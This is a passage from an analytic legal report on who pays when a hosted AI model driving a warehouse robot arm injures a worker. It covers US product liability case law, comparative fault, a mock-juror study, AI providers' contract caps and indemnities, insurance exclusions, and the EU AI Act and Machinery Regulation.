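Under one of California's tests for a design defect, once the worker proves that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. In many other states, the worker has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

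The arm with no command expiry does badly on either version. Discarding a stale command takes little code, and obeying one has no obvious benefit. For the model, the obvious alternative design is the one it replaced. If the old model keeps the arm away from the worker when given the same camera images, a safer design was feasible and had been in service two days earlier. The provider would presumably answer that the new model is safer overall.

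Ian Stewart, a product liability lawyer writing for CLM, asks what counts as "the design" when a robot's neural network keeps changing after sale. This is less of a problem for the warehouse model, which changed in one identifiable update, but only if the provider kept both versions. Stewart thinks failure to warn may be the easiest claim to bring over robots in homes. One example is NEO, a home robot sold by 1X Technologies. Stewart says it is 60 to 70 percent autonomous and a person in a VR headset does the rest. Buyers may not realise that this person can see into their home.

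In the warehouse example, a warning about command expiry should have gone to the integrator, since it would have been useless to the worker. The device maker should have told integrators that commands to its arm never expire, and the provider should probably have announced the update. Both companies would argue that the integrator would have ignored a warning. Some courts presume that people heed an adequate warning, so the worker would not have to prove to them what the integrator would have done.

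### Whether a hosted model is a product

The arm and a finished picking station are plainly products. It is an open question whether the provider's model is one too. The worker can use the defect rules against the model provider only if it is, and otherwise must prove negligence.

The first important ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A Florida mother sued after her teenage son killed himself following long exchanges with characters on the Character.AI app. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company argued product liability did not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, let the product liability claim proceed. Her order, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, treats the app as a product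 for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it.

That limit should not bar a claim by a worker hit by a robot arm, because the model's output goes to a machine rather than a reader. For the same reason, Europe's exclusion of information should not bar such a claim either.

*Garcia* is still thin authority. Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue, and had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling. Eric Goldman's blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* had warned that early wins of this kind might turn out to be "false hope" for plaintiffs. Rulings on other software point both ways:

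| Case | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Social media addiction cases (2023) | Federal trial court, California | Certain design features count as products |
| *Social Media Cases* (2023) | State trial court, California | Platforms are not products, but negligence claims may proceed |
| *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025) | State appeals court, Missouri | A ride-hailing app is a product |
| *Garcia* (2025) | Federal trial court, Florida | A chatbot app is a product as far as its design is concerned |
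| *K.G.M. v. Meta* (2026) | State trial court, California | No product liability, but the jury found negligence |

In the last of these, a jury in March 2026 found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The plaintiffs won even though the court refused to extend product liability to the platforms, a refusal that SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* criticises. A plaintiff with good evidence of carelessness may not need the court to classify the system as a product.

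The suits against OpenAI may give California a clearer answer. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve cases that a San Francisco court consolidated in February. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and harmed users or their relatives by reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a separate Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. A company selling a model that drives robot arms would have difficulty making the first argument, because it knows that its output moves heavy machinery and can guess that people stand nearby.

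Even if a model counts as a product, these rules apply only if someone sold or commercially distributed it. Ramakrishnan notes that this excludes a developer's internal use of a model and private access for outside testers. So if the provider had lent the integrator an unreleased model to test in a working warehouse, the worker might have only a negligence claim. The European directive has a similar gap for products that have not reached the market.

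### The component-parts rule

A robot model is usually one part of somebody else's machine, and American law treats suppliers of parts leniently. The standard statement of the rule is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that many courts follow although it does not bind them. A supplier of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

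- the component was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm, or
- the supplier *substantially participated* in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

A company that sells a sound, general-purpose part and leaves the design of the larger product to others therefore isn't liable under this rule. A valve maker can't study every plant where its valves may be used. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's Supreme Court doubted that manufacturers could insure against the unknown hazards of all the products that others might use with theirs.

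Suppose first that the warehouse model is a general one sold to anybody through an API, and that the integrator connected it using the provider's public guide. Publishing a guide and sample code is probably not substantial participation, since under the Restatement's commentary technical advice alone is not enough. The worker would then have to show that the model itself was defective. If the update made arms drift towards people in many installations, the model looks defective. If the same output was harmless elsewhere, and dangerous here only because this arm was fast and acted on late commands, the fault lies in how the integrator combined the parts.

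When a model is fine-tuned for one robot, the provider's liability depends largely on who did the tuning. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that licenses a model to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases. Ramakrishnan finds it hard to believe that a court would make the developer pay for the resulting misdiagnosis unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. An integrator that tunes its own copy of a robot model is in the same position as the university. At the other extreme, if the provider's engineers train the model on the integrator's data, choose the length of the action chunks, test the result on the arm and keep updating it, that is very likely substantial participation. The provider would then share liability for a dangerous combination even if its model was sound.

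Physical Intelligence's hosted gateway, where customers adapt a model on the company's computers, falls somewhere in between. The Restatement's commentary also says that building a part to the buyer's specification does not by itself count as participation, and a court might treat self-service tuning the same way. The provider's argument would weaken each time its staff helped a customer.

*Garcia* offers some guidance, because the mother also sued Google as a component supplier. Conway held that Google would not be a component supplier merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. But the mother alleged that Google had also contributed intellectual property, AI technology and the specialised processors without which the app "wouldn't be a product". Conway found these allegations sufficient for substantial participation. She contrasted them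 with an earlier case in which a company was not liable on the basis that it had designed car seats jointly with a carmaker.

A plaintiff suing the provider of a hosted robot model would cite this ruling, since the provider supplies both the model and the computers it runs on. But it would be a mistake to rely on it too heavily, because Judge Conway did not have to decide whether the allegations about Google were true.

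### California's AB 316 and Congress

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the warehouse, neither the provider nor the integrator could avoid liability by arguing that the model chose the movement on its own.

AB 316 leaves every other defence in place. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and other people's fault, so the provider may blame the speed limit and the missing command expiry. The worker still has to prove negligence or a defect, because the statute creates no new liability.

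Courts will have to distinguish the defence that the model acted by itself, which is now barred, from the defence that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, which is still allowed. The bar may not change many cases. Ramakrishnan found no suit over a model's dangerous behaviour in which the developer claimed it was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

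The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would create a federal right to sue AI developers on product liability principles. It would then matter much less whether AI counts as a product or a service. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. It lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

Congress could instead displace state claims. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The moratorium might not have stopped injury suits anyway, because negligence law applies to everyone and is not specific to AI. An executive order of December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal state injury law by order. Federal law already displaces many claims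 over particular products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state claims over medical devices that had gone through the strictest federal approval, so a patient hurt by such a device may have a weaker case than the warehouse worker.

### When the worker is partly to blame

The worker reached into the arm's work area, and every defendant will mention it. Under *comparative negligence*, the court reduces the compensation by the worker's share of the fault. Many states add a threshold above which the worker gets nothing. A few keep the older rule of *contributory negligence*, under which any fault at all defeats a negligence claim. For a loss of $120,000, the worker could collect:

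| Rule | Example | Worker 25% at fault | Worker 50% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative negligence | California | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Barred at 50% or more | Georgia | $90,000 | $0 |
| Barred above 50% | Texas | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Contributory negligence | Maryland | $0 | $0 |

States also differ on what happens when one defendant cannot pay. Suppose the worker's damages are $120,000, and the jury puts 25 percent of the fault on the worker, 40 percent on the provider, 20 percent on the integrator and 15 percent on the device maker. If the integrator is insolvent, the worker still collects $90,000 from the other two companies under joint and several liability. Under *several liability*, each company owes only its own share, so the worker gets $66,000.

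Some states also set a threshold of fault. In Pennsylvania, a defendant with at least 60 percent of the fault can owe all the damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which the jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer over the threshold. A cloud-hosted model's mistakes could put an integrator over it in the same way.

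The operator's fault can reduce the award even if the operator is not a defendant. Many states let a jury assign fault to an employer that workers' compensation protects from suit, which gives each supplier a strong reason to blame the operator. If the worker is blameless but the operator is 30 percent at fault, suppliers that owe only their own shares pay $84,000 of the $120,000. In Utah, the suppliers would pay the full $120,000, because the state redistributes the fault of protected parties to the other parties at fault when it totals less than 40 percent. If the operator were 40 percent at fault, the suppliers would pay only $72,000.

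### How mock jurors divide the blame

Jurors may also want to blame the model itself, which has no money and cannot be a defendant. To test where people place the blame, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four cases, none of which involved a robot. The cases were a fake kidnapping scam, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

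The participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. They divided it again after learning that an AI system cannot bear legal fault. In a third round, they learned rules on shared fault like those above, and a calculator showed them what their percentages meant in dollars.

Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36 percent) put some blame on the AI in at least one. Three participants who gave identical first answers for the leaked manuscript show what could happen next:

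| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

On a $120,000 loss under comparative negligence, the middle revision would cost the victim $2,400 and the last one $18,000.

The victim, the user or both took on some of the AI's blame in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed it, or 73 percent. That figure depends on the contestable assumption that the deployer should bear all the AI's blame. If the neutral outcome is instead to scale up everyone's original share proportionally, the victim, the user or both took on more than their share in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27 percent, and the victim did in only 13 of those. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that some jurors would shift a model's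 blame onto an injured person, but not that most would.

The thresholds had little effect. Participants who had learned about a threshold moved across it in 10 of 258 judgments, against 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10 to exactly 51 percent, just enough to make it liable for everything, and justified this with an assumption that was not in the case. Across all the rules, learning about a threshold raised the share of judgments on the side that favored the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

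Nguyen and colleagues suggest making everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI jointly and severally liable, since jurors seem unlikely to invent fault to trigger the rule. This would protect a victim when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to the victim. The experiment also differs from a real trial, where jurors deliberate together, hear lawyers and, in a robot case, could blame several companies rather than one deployer. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, covered in the discussion of records, a real jury had to divide fault between a driver and a carmaker.

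### Whether liability makes developers more careful

The economic case for liability is that a company that must pay for injuries will prevent those that cost less to prevent than to compensate. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose work Ramakrishnan discusses, argues that negligence law is bad at creating this incentive for developers of advanced AI. If a model does something that current science could not predict or prevent, a court cannot identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Strict liability would make the developer pay even then, which would give it a reason to consider whether to release the model at all.

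Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk could also be negligent, because courts have held that selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to use can be negligent. A developer that told a jury it had no way to make its model safe would risk *punitive damages*, which are extra sums that punish the defendant.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, also favour strict or no-fault schemes, because human and machine contributions can become too entangled for anyone to trace a cause. This argument applies reasonably well to the inside of a neural network but less well to the warehouse, where somebody could have recorded the speed setting, the age of the command and the model version.

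Ramakrishnan argues against strict liability on the ground that general-purpose models bring large benefits for which their developers are never paid. A developer that must pay for every harm but collects only part of the benefit will hold back useful abilities, such as answering questions about medicine doses. This argument is good for chatbots but weaker for a packing robot, whose owner pays for nearly everything useful it does.

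A more awkward objection to both negligence and strict liability is that a developer investigating its model's dangers creates evidence for the people who will sue it. That evidence may help them prove causation, and it may show that the company knew of the risk, which would allow them to seek punitive damages. In *Garcia*, Google's employees had studied the dangers of its own models, and allegations about their internal reports helped persuade Conway that Google might have known Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Lawyers who read that order could easily advise developers to record less of what they find.

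One reply is that careful testing is also a company's best evidence of reasonable care, and OpenAI has relied on its testing in this way. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks companies still have an incentive not to look for problems. Regulators can require drug and car makers to run tests and submit reports, even if the companies' lawyers advise against it. AI developers have had much less of this oversight.

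Another proposed remedy is strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, so that knowing about a risk no longer counts against the developer. Ramakrishnan thinks this would help only partly. Evidence of bad conduct would still raise punitive damages, and evidence that a model causes injuries would hurt the developer's case even more than it does now, because under strict liability the plaintiff mainly has to prove causation.

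Legislators could instead penalize developers for not investigating risks. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against a developer that injures someone and either failed to look for and disclose such harms or never hired independent investigators. But extra damages would do little to deter a developer already facing claims larger than its assets, and Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt and give independent parties the power to check that they do.

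## How contracts and insurance shift the cost between the companies

The worker with the broken wrist can collect €120,000 whatever the companies have agreed among themselves. In the European version of the accident, the provider's share was €60,000, the integrator's €36,000 and the device maker's €24,000, assuming no contract changed the split. A company that uses a hosted model normally accepts the provider's standard terms, which can move most or all of the provider's share to the integrator.

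The provider's terms shift the cost between the companies with a *cap*, which limits what one company owes the other, and an *indemnity*, which is a promise to cover another company's losses from a claim. The terms also restrict what customers may do with the model, and a customer that breaks a restriction usually has to indemnify the provider for the consequences.

### What customers may not do with the model

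Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, include a "Hardware Safety" clause for models that can control robots. The customer acknowledges that Google has not tested these models with every make of robot, that they may act unpredictably, and that Google does not warrant their safety. The customer also agrees to run its hardware "completely at your own risk" and not to use the models in safety-critical work, which includes healthcare, transportation and any other area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 repeats the ban almost word for word.

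A stricter rule for medical uses bars customers from using the Gemini API in clinical practice, or in any way that a medical device regulator oversees or has to approve. A company therefore couldn't connect Gemini to an insulin pump through this API even if the regulator approved the device.

Customers of the Gemini API must also accept the general terms for all Google APIs (Google, 2021). These forbid any activity where the use or failure of an API could lead to death, personal injury or environmental damage. Read literally, this covers almost any robot strong enough to hurt somebody, but Google seems to have meant something narrower, since its examples are nuclear facilities, air traffic control and life support.

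OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include medicine, critical infrastructure and product safety components. If this rule applied to the warehouse arm, it would in effect ban an OpenAI model from driving the arm directly, because nobody can review motor commands that arrive many times a second. Moving boxes is not obviously a sensitive area, but the list is not exhaustive, and the rule covers actions that materially affect a person's safety. An integrator that relied on the model to notice hands near the gripper would be using it much like a safety component.

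### Caps and indemnities

The services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025 makes the customer solely responsible for all use of the model's outputs. The customer must also indemnify OpenAI for third-party claims related to its applications, its content, or any use that breaks the agreement. A picking station that runs on the model would be the integrator's application, so the indemnity appears to cover a claim by the injured worker even if the integrator did nothing wrong.

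OpenAI promises to indemnify the customer only for claims about intellectual property, such as copyright. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend this to claims that an output infringes someone's rights, but not if the customer used the output in combination with other companies' products, as robot integrators routinely do. Even with this extension, the indemnity would not cover a physical injury such as a broken wrist.

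The agreement also limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, willful misconduct or indemnities, so the customer's largest exposure, its indemnity, has no limit. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, has a newer version of the agreement, in force since January 2026, with the same twelve-month cap.

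Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have a similar cap but a narrower indemnity. The customer covers claims related to the inputs and other data it provides, and claims related to uses that break Anthropic's policies or restrictions. It does not give a general indemnity for its applications, and it need not pay to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law. Camera images are inputs, so a provider could argue that the indemnity covers every injury caused by a camera-guided robot. A court might well reject that reading, because it would make the rest of the clause nearly pointless.

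Google's general terms limit Google's liability to six months of payments or, if Google prefers, to supplying the API again, but they don't limit the customer's liability. Business customers indemnify Google for misuse, for breaches of the terms, and for content or data they send to the API, but only "to the extent" that a claim arises from one of these. A court could therefore divide the loss between Google and the customer.

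Many European machine makers sell on standard conditions from Orgalim, a federation of technology industries, under which the buyer indemnifies the seller if the machine damages someone's property after delivery. The indemnity does not cover injuries, so it would not help the device maker with the injured wrist.

The contracts also determine how much warning an integrator gets of a new model. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI has to notify customers of an update only if it materially reduces what the service can do. A notified customer has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must then give thirty days' notice. OpenAI does not have to give notice of an update that changes how an arm moves but removes no function. In the warehouse, the arm struck the worker two days after the update, so even an integrator that had received a notice would still have been within the five-day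 decision period.

### The warehouse accident under these terms

Suppose the integrator paid the provider €18,000 in equal monthly payments over the year before the accident, and the device maker has no contract with the provider. Assume for now that every clause is enforceable.

If the worker collects the whole €120,000 from the integrator, the integrator can recover €24,000 from the device maker. It would also be entitled to €60,000 from the provider, but the cap cuts that to €18,000. The integrator bears the remaining €42,000, which raises its cost from €36,000 to €78,000.

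If the worker collects from the provider instead, the provider can claim under the indemnity. The device maker still owes its €24,000, and under terms like OpenAI's, the integrator has to cover the other €96,000, because the cap doesn't apply to indemnities. Under OpenAI's terms, the integrator would also owe the provider's reasonable legal fees.

A mutual cap, which limits both companies' liability, can also leave the provider worse off. Suppose the provider has compensated the worker, but its indemnity is too narrow to cover the claim. It then has only its ordinary right of recourse against the integrator for €36,000. The cap reduces this to €18,000, so the provider ends up paying €78,000.

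| Terms that apply | Who pays the worker first | Model provider | Integrator | Device maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap or indemnity | Any of the three | €60,000 | €36,000 | €24,000 |
| Twelve-month cap | Integrator | €18,000 | €78,000 | €24,000 |
| Six-month cap | Integrator | €9,000 | €87,000 | €24,000 |
| Indemnity for the customer's applications | Provider | €0 | €96,000 | €24,000 |
| Mutual twelve-month cap, no indemnity for this claim | Provider | €78,000 | €18,000 | €24,000 |

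So the worker's choice of whom to sue does not affect the worker's compensation, but it can shift tens of thousands of euros between the provider and the integrator. The device maker pays €24,000 in every case because it has agreed to none of these terms. If the device maker had compensated the worker, it could claim the full €60,000 share from the provider, which would then have to seek reimbursement from the integrator.

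OpenAI limits its liability "under the agreement", and Google limits its liability for claims "under the Terms". The integrator could argue that these caps do not apply because its right to recover the provider's share comes from product liability law, not from the contract. If a court agreed, the provider would owe the full €60,000. Anthropic's cap is harder to avoid because it expressly extends to negligence and strict product liability.

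### What a court may refuse to enforce

California law, which governs Google's terms, doesn't let a company exempt itself from liability for its own fraud or willful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court applied this rule to caps on damages for willful injury. The rule is of little use to the integrator, because a provider that released a bad update in good faith did not injure anyone willfully.

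Customers have a better argument under California law. If an indemnity doesn't mention the protected company's own negligence, California courts normally don't apply it to harm caused by that company's active negligence. Neither Google's indemnity nor OpenAI's mentions the provider's own negligence. A provider that released a new robot model without testing it around people might therefore have to bear its own share of the cost, at least where California law applies.

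German courts are stricter about standard terms, even between businesses. They generally don't let a company exclude liability for gross negligence in such terms, and they tend to strike out standard clauses that make the other side pay regardless of fault. But a German integrator may never get to make these arguments, because Google's terms require disputes to be heard in Santa Clara County courts, while Anthropic's European customers contract with its Irish company under Irish law and must arbitrate disputes in Dublin.

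An integrator with enough bargaining power can try to change the terms before signing. The version of the agreement that OpenAI offers US government buyers, which the government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026, drops the customer's promise of indemnity. Its liability cap also doesn't apply to injury or death caused by the licensor's negligence. This is weak evidence of what a small robotics company could get, because federal law generally prevents agencies from promising open-ended indemnities, so OpenAI had to drop that clause to sell to them. But it shows that OpenAI will accept unlimited liability for negligent injury, at least for some customers.

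The integrator can also pass the cost on to the operator through its own sales contract. In most American states, a supplier can enforce an operator's written promise to indemnify it, even though workers' compensation protects the operator from suits by its own employees. An integrator that agrees to indemnify the provider but gets no indemnity from the operator bears both the provider's share and its own.

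### Whether a ban on safety-critical use protects the provider

Google offers ER 2 for controlling robots but forbids customers to use it for safety-critical work. If the warehouse integrator broke that ban, it must indemnify Google, and Google can argue that the accident resulted from a prohibited use.

There is a good case for taking the ban seriously. Google can't test its model with every arm, gripper and building, but the integrator can test the one installation it sells. The ban is also sound engineering, because a model that sometimes misjudges a scene should not be the only thing protecting people. A company that can't rely on the model for protection has to install a light curtain or a speed limit. On this reading, the integrator may let the model choose which box to pick, but may not depend on it to keep the arm away from a worker. An integrator that quadrupled the speed limit and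 added no other protection would have little basis for objecting to the ban.

One argument against reading the ban broadly is that it would prohibit much of what Google sells the model for, since a malfunction in almost any industrial robot could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. The model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2.0 lists its intended use as enabling robots to understand their surroundings and reports "significant gains" in human safety monitoring. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* normally allow customers to use preview models only for testing, but Google lifts this restriction for ER 2.0 on its Agent Platform. It would be odd for Google to permit commercial use of a robot model and then treat its use in every ordinary commercial robot as a breach.

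The wording of the Hardware Safety clause supports the narrower reading. It includes a request that customers "use discretion" before using the models in production, commercial or public environments, which would make little sense if the same sentence banned every robot that could hurt a person. Courts also tend to interpret an unclear standard term against the company that wrote it.

The ban therefore probably protects Google well against an integrator that uses the model to control a medical device, because the terms name healthcare and any customer can see that the use is prohibited. If the model controls a warehouse arm, the ban probably protects Google only if the integrator relied on the model for safety. The ban does little to protect Google from the injured worker's own claim in Europe, because a company that sells a model for robots can hardly call its use in a robot unforeseeable.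 An American jury could hear about the ban when deciding whether Google took reasonable care, but it could also hear how Google advertised the model.

A provider could make its ban more convincing by defining it by function. It could allow the model to plan and move, but forbid customers to rely on it for detecting people or stopping the machine, and require a separate system for those jobs. Customers would then know what they had to build, and a court could tell whether they had built it.

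### What insurers cover

An indemnity is worth only as much as the company that gave it can pay. If the integrator has €20,000 in the bank and no insurance, the provider probably won't recover most of the €96,000 it is owed.

In the United States, a business normally insures against injuries to outsiders with a commercial general liability policy. The standard form covers the business's own liability for an injury, and also another company's liability that the business agreed to take on in certain kinds of contract, which can include an indemnity to a model provider. An integrator with such a policy might therefore be insured for both its own share and the provider's.

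Since January 2026, insurers have been able to remove much of that cover with standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms for American insurers. Its broadest generative AI endorsement, form CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Form CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation, and would leave the broken wrist covered. Form CG 35 08 adds an exclusion to separate policies that cover products and completed work. All three are optional, so two integrators that buy the same basic policy can have very different cover.

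Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. This definition clearly covers a model like ER 2, which outputs text, but less clearly covers one that outputs motor commands. An insurer would argue that the commands are responses, while the integrator would argue that moving a gripper is not generating content. American courts generally read unclear exclusions against the insurer, so the integrator would have a reasonable chance of winning.

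The phrase "arising out of" may matter more, because many American courts read it broadly and require only some causal connection. Suppose the model's movement was ordinary and the wrist broke only because the integrator had raised the speed limit. The insurer could still argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, because the model was controlling the arm. If that argument succeeded, the integrator would lose its cover for a conventional engineering mistake.

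Software companies often also buy cyber insurance and errors and omissions insurance, which covers customers' losses from faulty work, but both commonly exclude bodily injury. An integrator could therefore have three liability policies and none that covers the wrist injury. A provider or operator that asks for proof of insurance may not notice, because the usual one-page certificate shows the policy limits but need not list the exclusions.

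Insurers' main worry about AI is that many customers depend on the same model. One bad update could cause accidents at hundreds of sites in a week, whereas a badly fitted guard injures people at only one. This risk is real for hosted models, but it seems a better reason to limit the total payout from any one update than to exclude every injury involving a model. Insurers have covered industrial robots for decades, and a broken wrist costs the same whatever kind of software controlled the robot.

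Some insurers now sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla began offering AI liability policies with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. These products largely cover software problems such as wrong answers, leaked data and poor performance, so a robot integrator would need to check that its policy also covers bodily injury.

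The European Directive does not require manufacturers to carry liability insurance. If the integrator is uninsured and insolvent, the provider loses both its indemnity and the integrator's contribution, and pays the €85,714 calculated earlier.

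## Who must test and supervise robots and machinery under EU law

Compensation rules apply only after someone is hurt, but other EU rules apply beforehand and require companies to assess risks, keep records and make sure a person can intervene. For a robot arm controlled by a hosted model, these duties come mainly from the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces an older machinery directive on 20 January 2027.

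Until July 2026, both laws were due to apply in full to a machine with high-risk AI. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026, "the Omnibus") changed that, so guides to the AI Act from 2024 and 2025 are now wrong about the dates and about machinery.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* AI systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list in the Act, such as protecting a water supply, or because it is part of a product that other EU safety law covers, such as a medical device. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and postponed the duties for both groups:

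| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

The recitals explain the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

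Besides the delay, the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, the list of product safety laws that the Act works alongside. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, which include medical devices. For products in Section B, which has always included cars, almost none of those duties apply directly, and lawmakers are supposed to write similar requirements into each product's own law.

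The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the member states. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems (including Articles 12 and 14, on logs and human oversight) and four other articles, on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They do not have to reflect Article 25, on the companies in the supply chain, or Article 26, on the company using the system. For about eighteen months from January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will apply without these additions.

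### When a model counts as high-risk

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system inside a product is high-risk if it is a *safety component* and the product needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. (A system that is itself the product needs only the assessment.)

A safety component is a part meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. The Omnibus excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of things like automation, convenience or performance, but it still treats any system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component.

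A picking model may be high-risk even though the company selling it will describe its purpose as automation, because a wrong output can send the arm into somebody. The model's failure arguably endangers nobody if a light curtain reliably stops the arm whatever the model does, but it plainly endangers people if there is no curtain. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. The final version may settle how much protection elsewhere in the machine affects the model's classification.

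Outside assessment matters more for the warehouse arm. The Machinery Regulation requires assessment by a *notified body*, an independent assessor approved by a member state, for only six categories of product. Robot arms in general aren't among them, so manufacturers assess their own. Two of the categories concern AI. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring ...", and the other covers machines with embedded systems that have such behaviour. A *safety function* is a protective function whose failure could increase the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm when a hand comes near.

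A model that only chooses boxes and moves the robot arm is therefore not high-risk, even though its mistakes can break someone's wrist. It could count as high-risk only if someone relies on it to protect people.

Even then, the wording fits a hosted model badly. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and the warehouse model doesn't learn while in use; its provider replaces it with a new version from time to time. It is also hard to call a model in a distant data centre "embedded" in an arm. If the provider sells the model separately, it has to meet the Machinery Regulation's definition of a safety component, which generally excludes parts the machine needs to work. A hosted model that both drives the arm and watches for hands could therefore fall outside both categories. A court would probably resist that reading, because it would let a company avoid outside assessment by moving its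 safety software off the machine.

### Provider, deployer and supplier

The AI Act uses "provider" for two different companies. One, the model provider of the earlier sections, develops a model and puts it on the market. The other, called the *system provider* below, puts a finished AI system on the market under its own name and has most of the duties for high-risk systems. In the warehouse, the system provider is normally the integrator. The deployer is the operator.

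Article 25 also makes a company the system provider if it

- puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market,
- substantially modifies such a system, and it remains high-risk, or
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these is the most likely for an integrator. If it buys a general assistant that answers questions about camera images and uses it to decide when a surgical device must stop, the integrator becomes the provider of a medical system, which the assistant's developer never sold. For products in Section A, Article 25 also makes the manufacturer the provider if the AI is sold with the product under the manufacturer's name.

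When responsibility moves in this way, the original provider has to help the new one. Under the Omnibus, this includes providing sufficient technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Google's ban on safety-critical use might well exempt it from these duties, though the ban looked rather weak as a defence against an injured worker.

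Article 25(4) covers companies that supply parts of a high-risk system without being its provider. The supplier and the system provider must have a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the system provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplies, which removes any doubt that the article covers hosted models. Free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. A supplier or system provider that ignores the duty can now be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

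The Act doesn't prescribe a form for the agreement, so a provider could try to meet the duty with its online terms. Terms like those in the previous section probably wouldn't qualify, because they mostly list what the provider does not promise. A useful agreement would cover, for example, how long an old version stays available for comparison and how much notice the integrator gets of a new one. Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use, though such a supplier would surely argue that it never agreed to supply a high-risk system.

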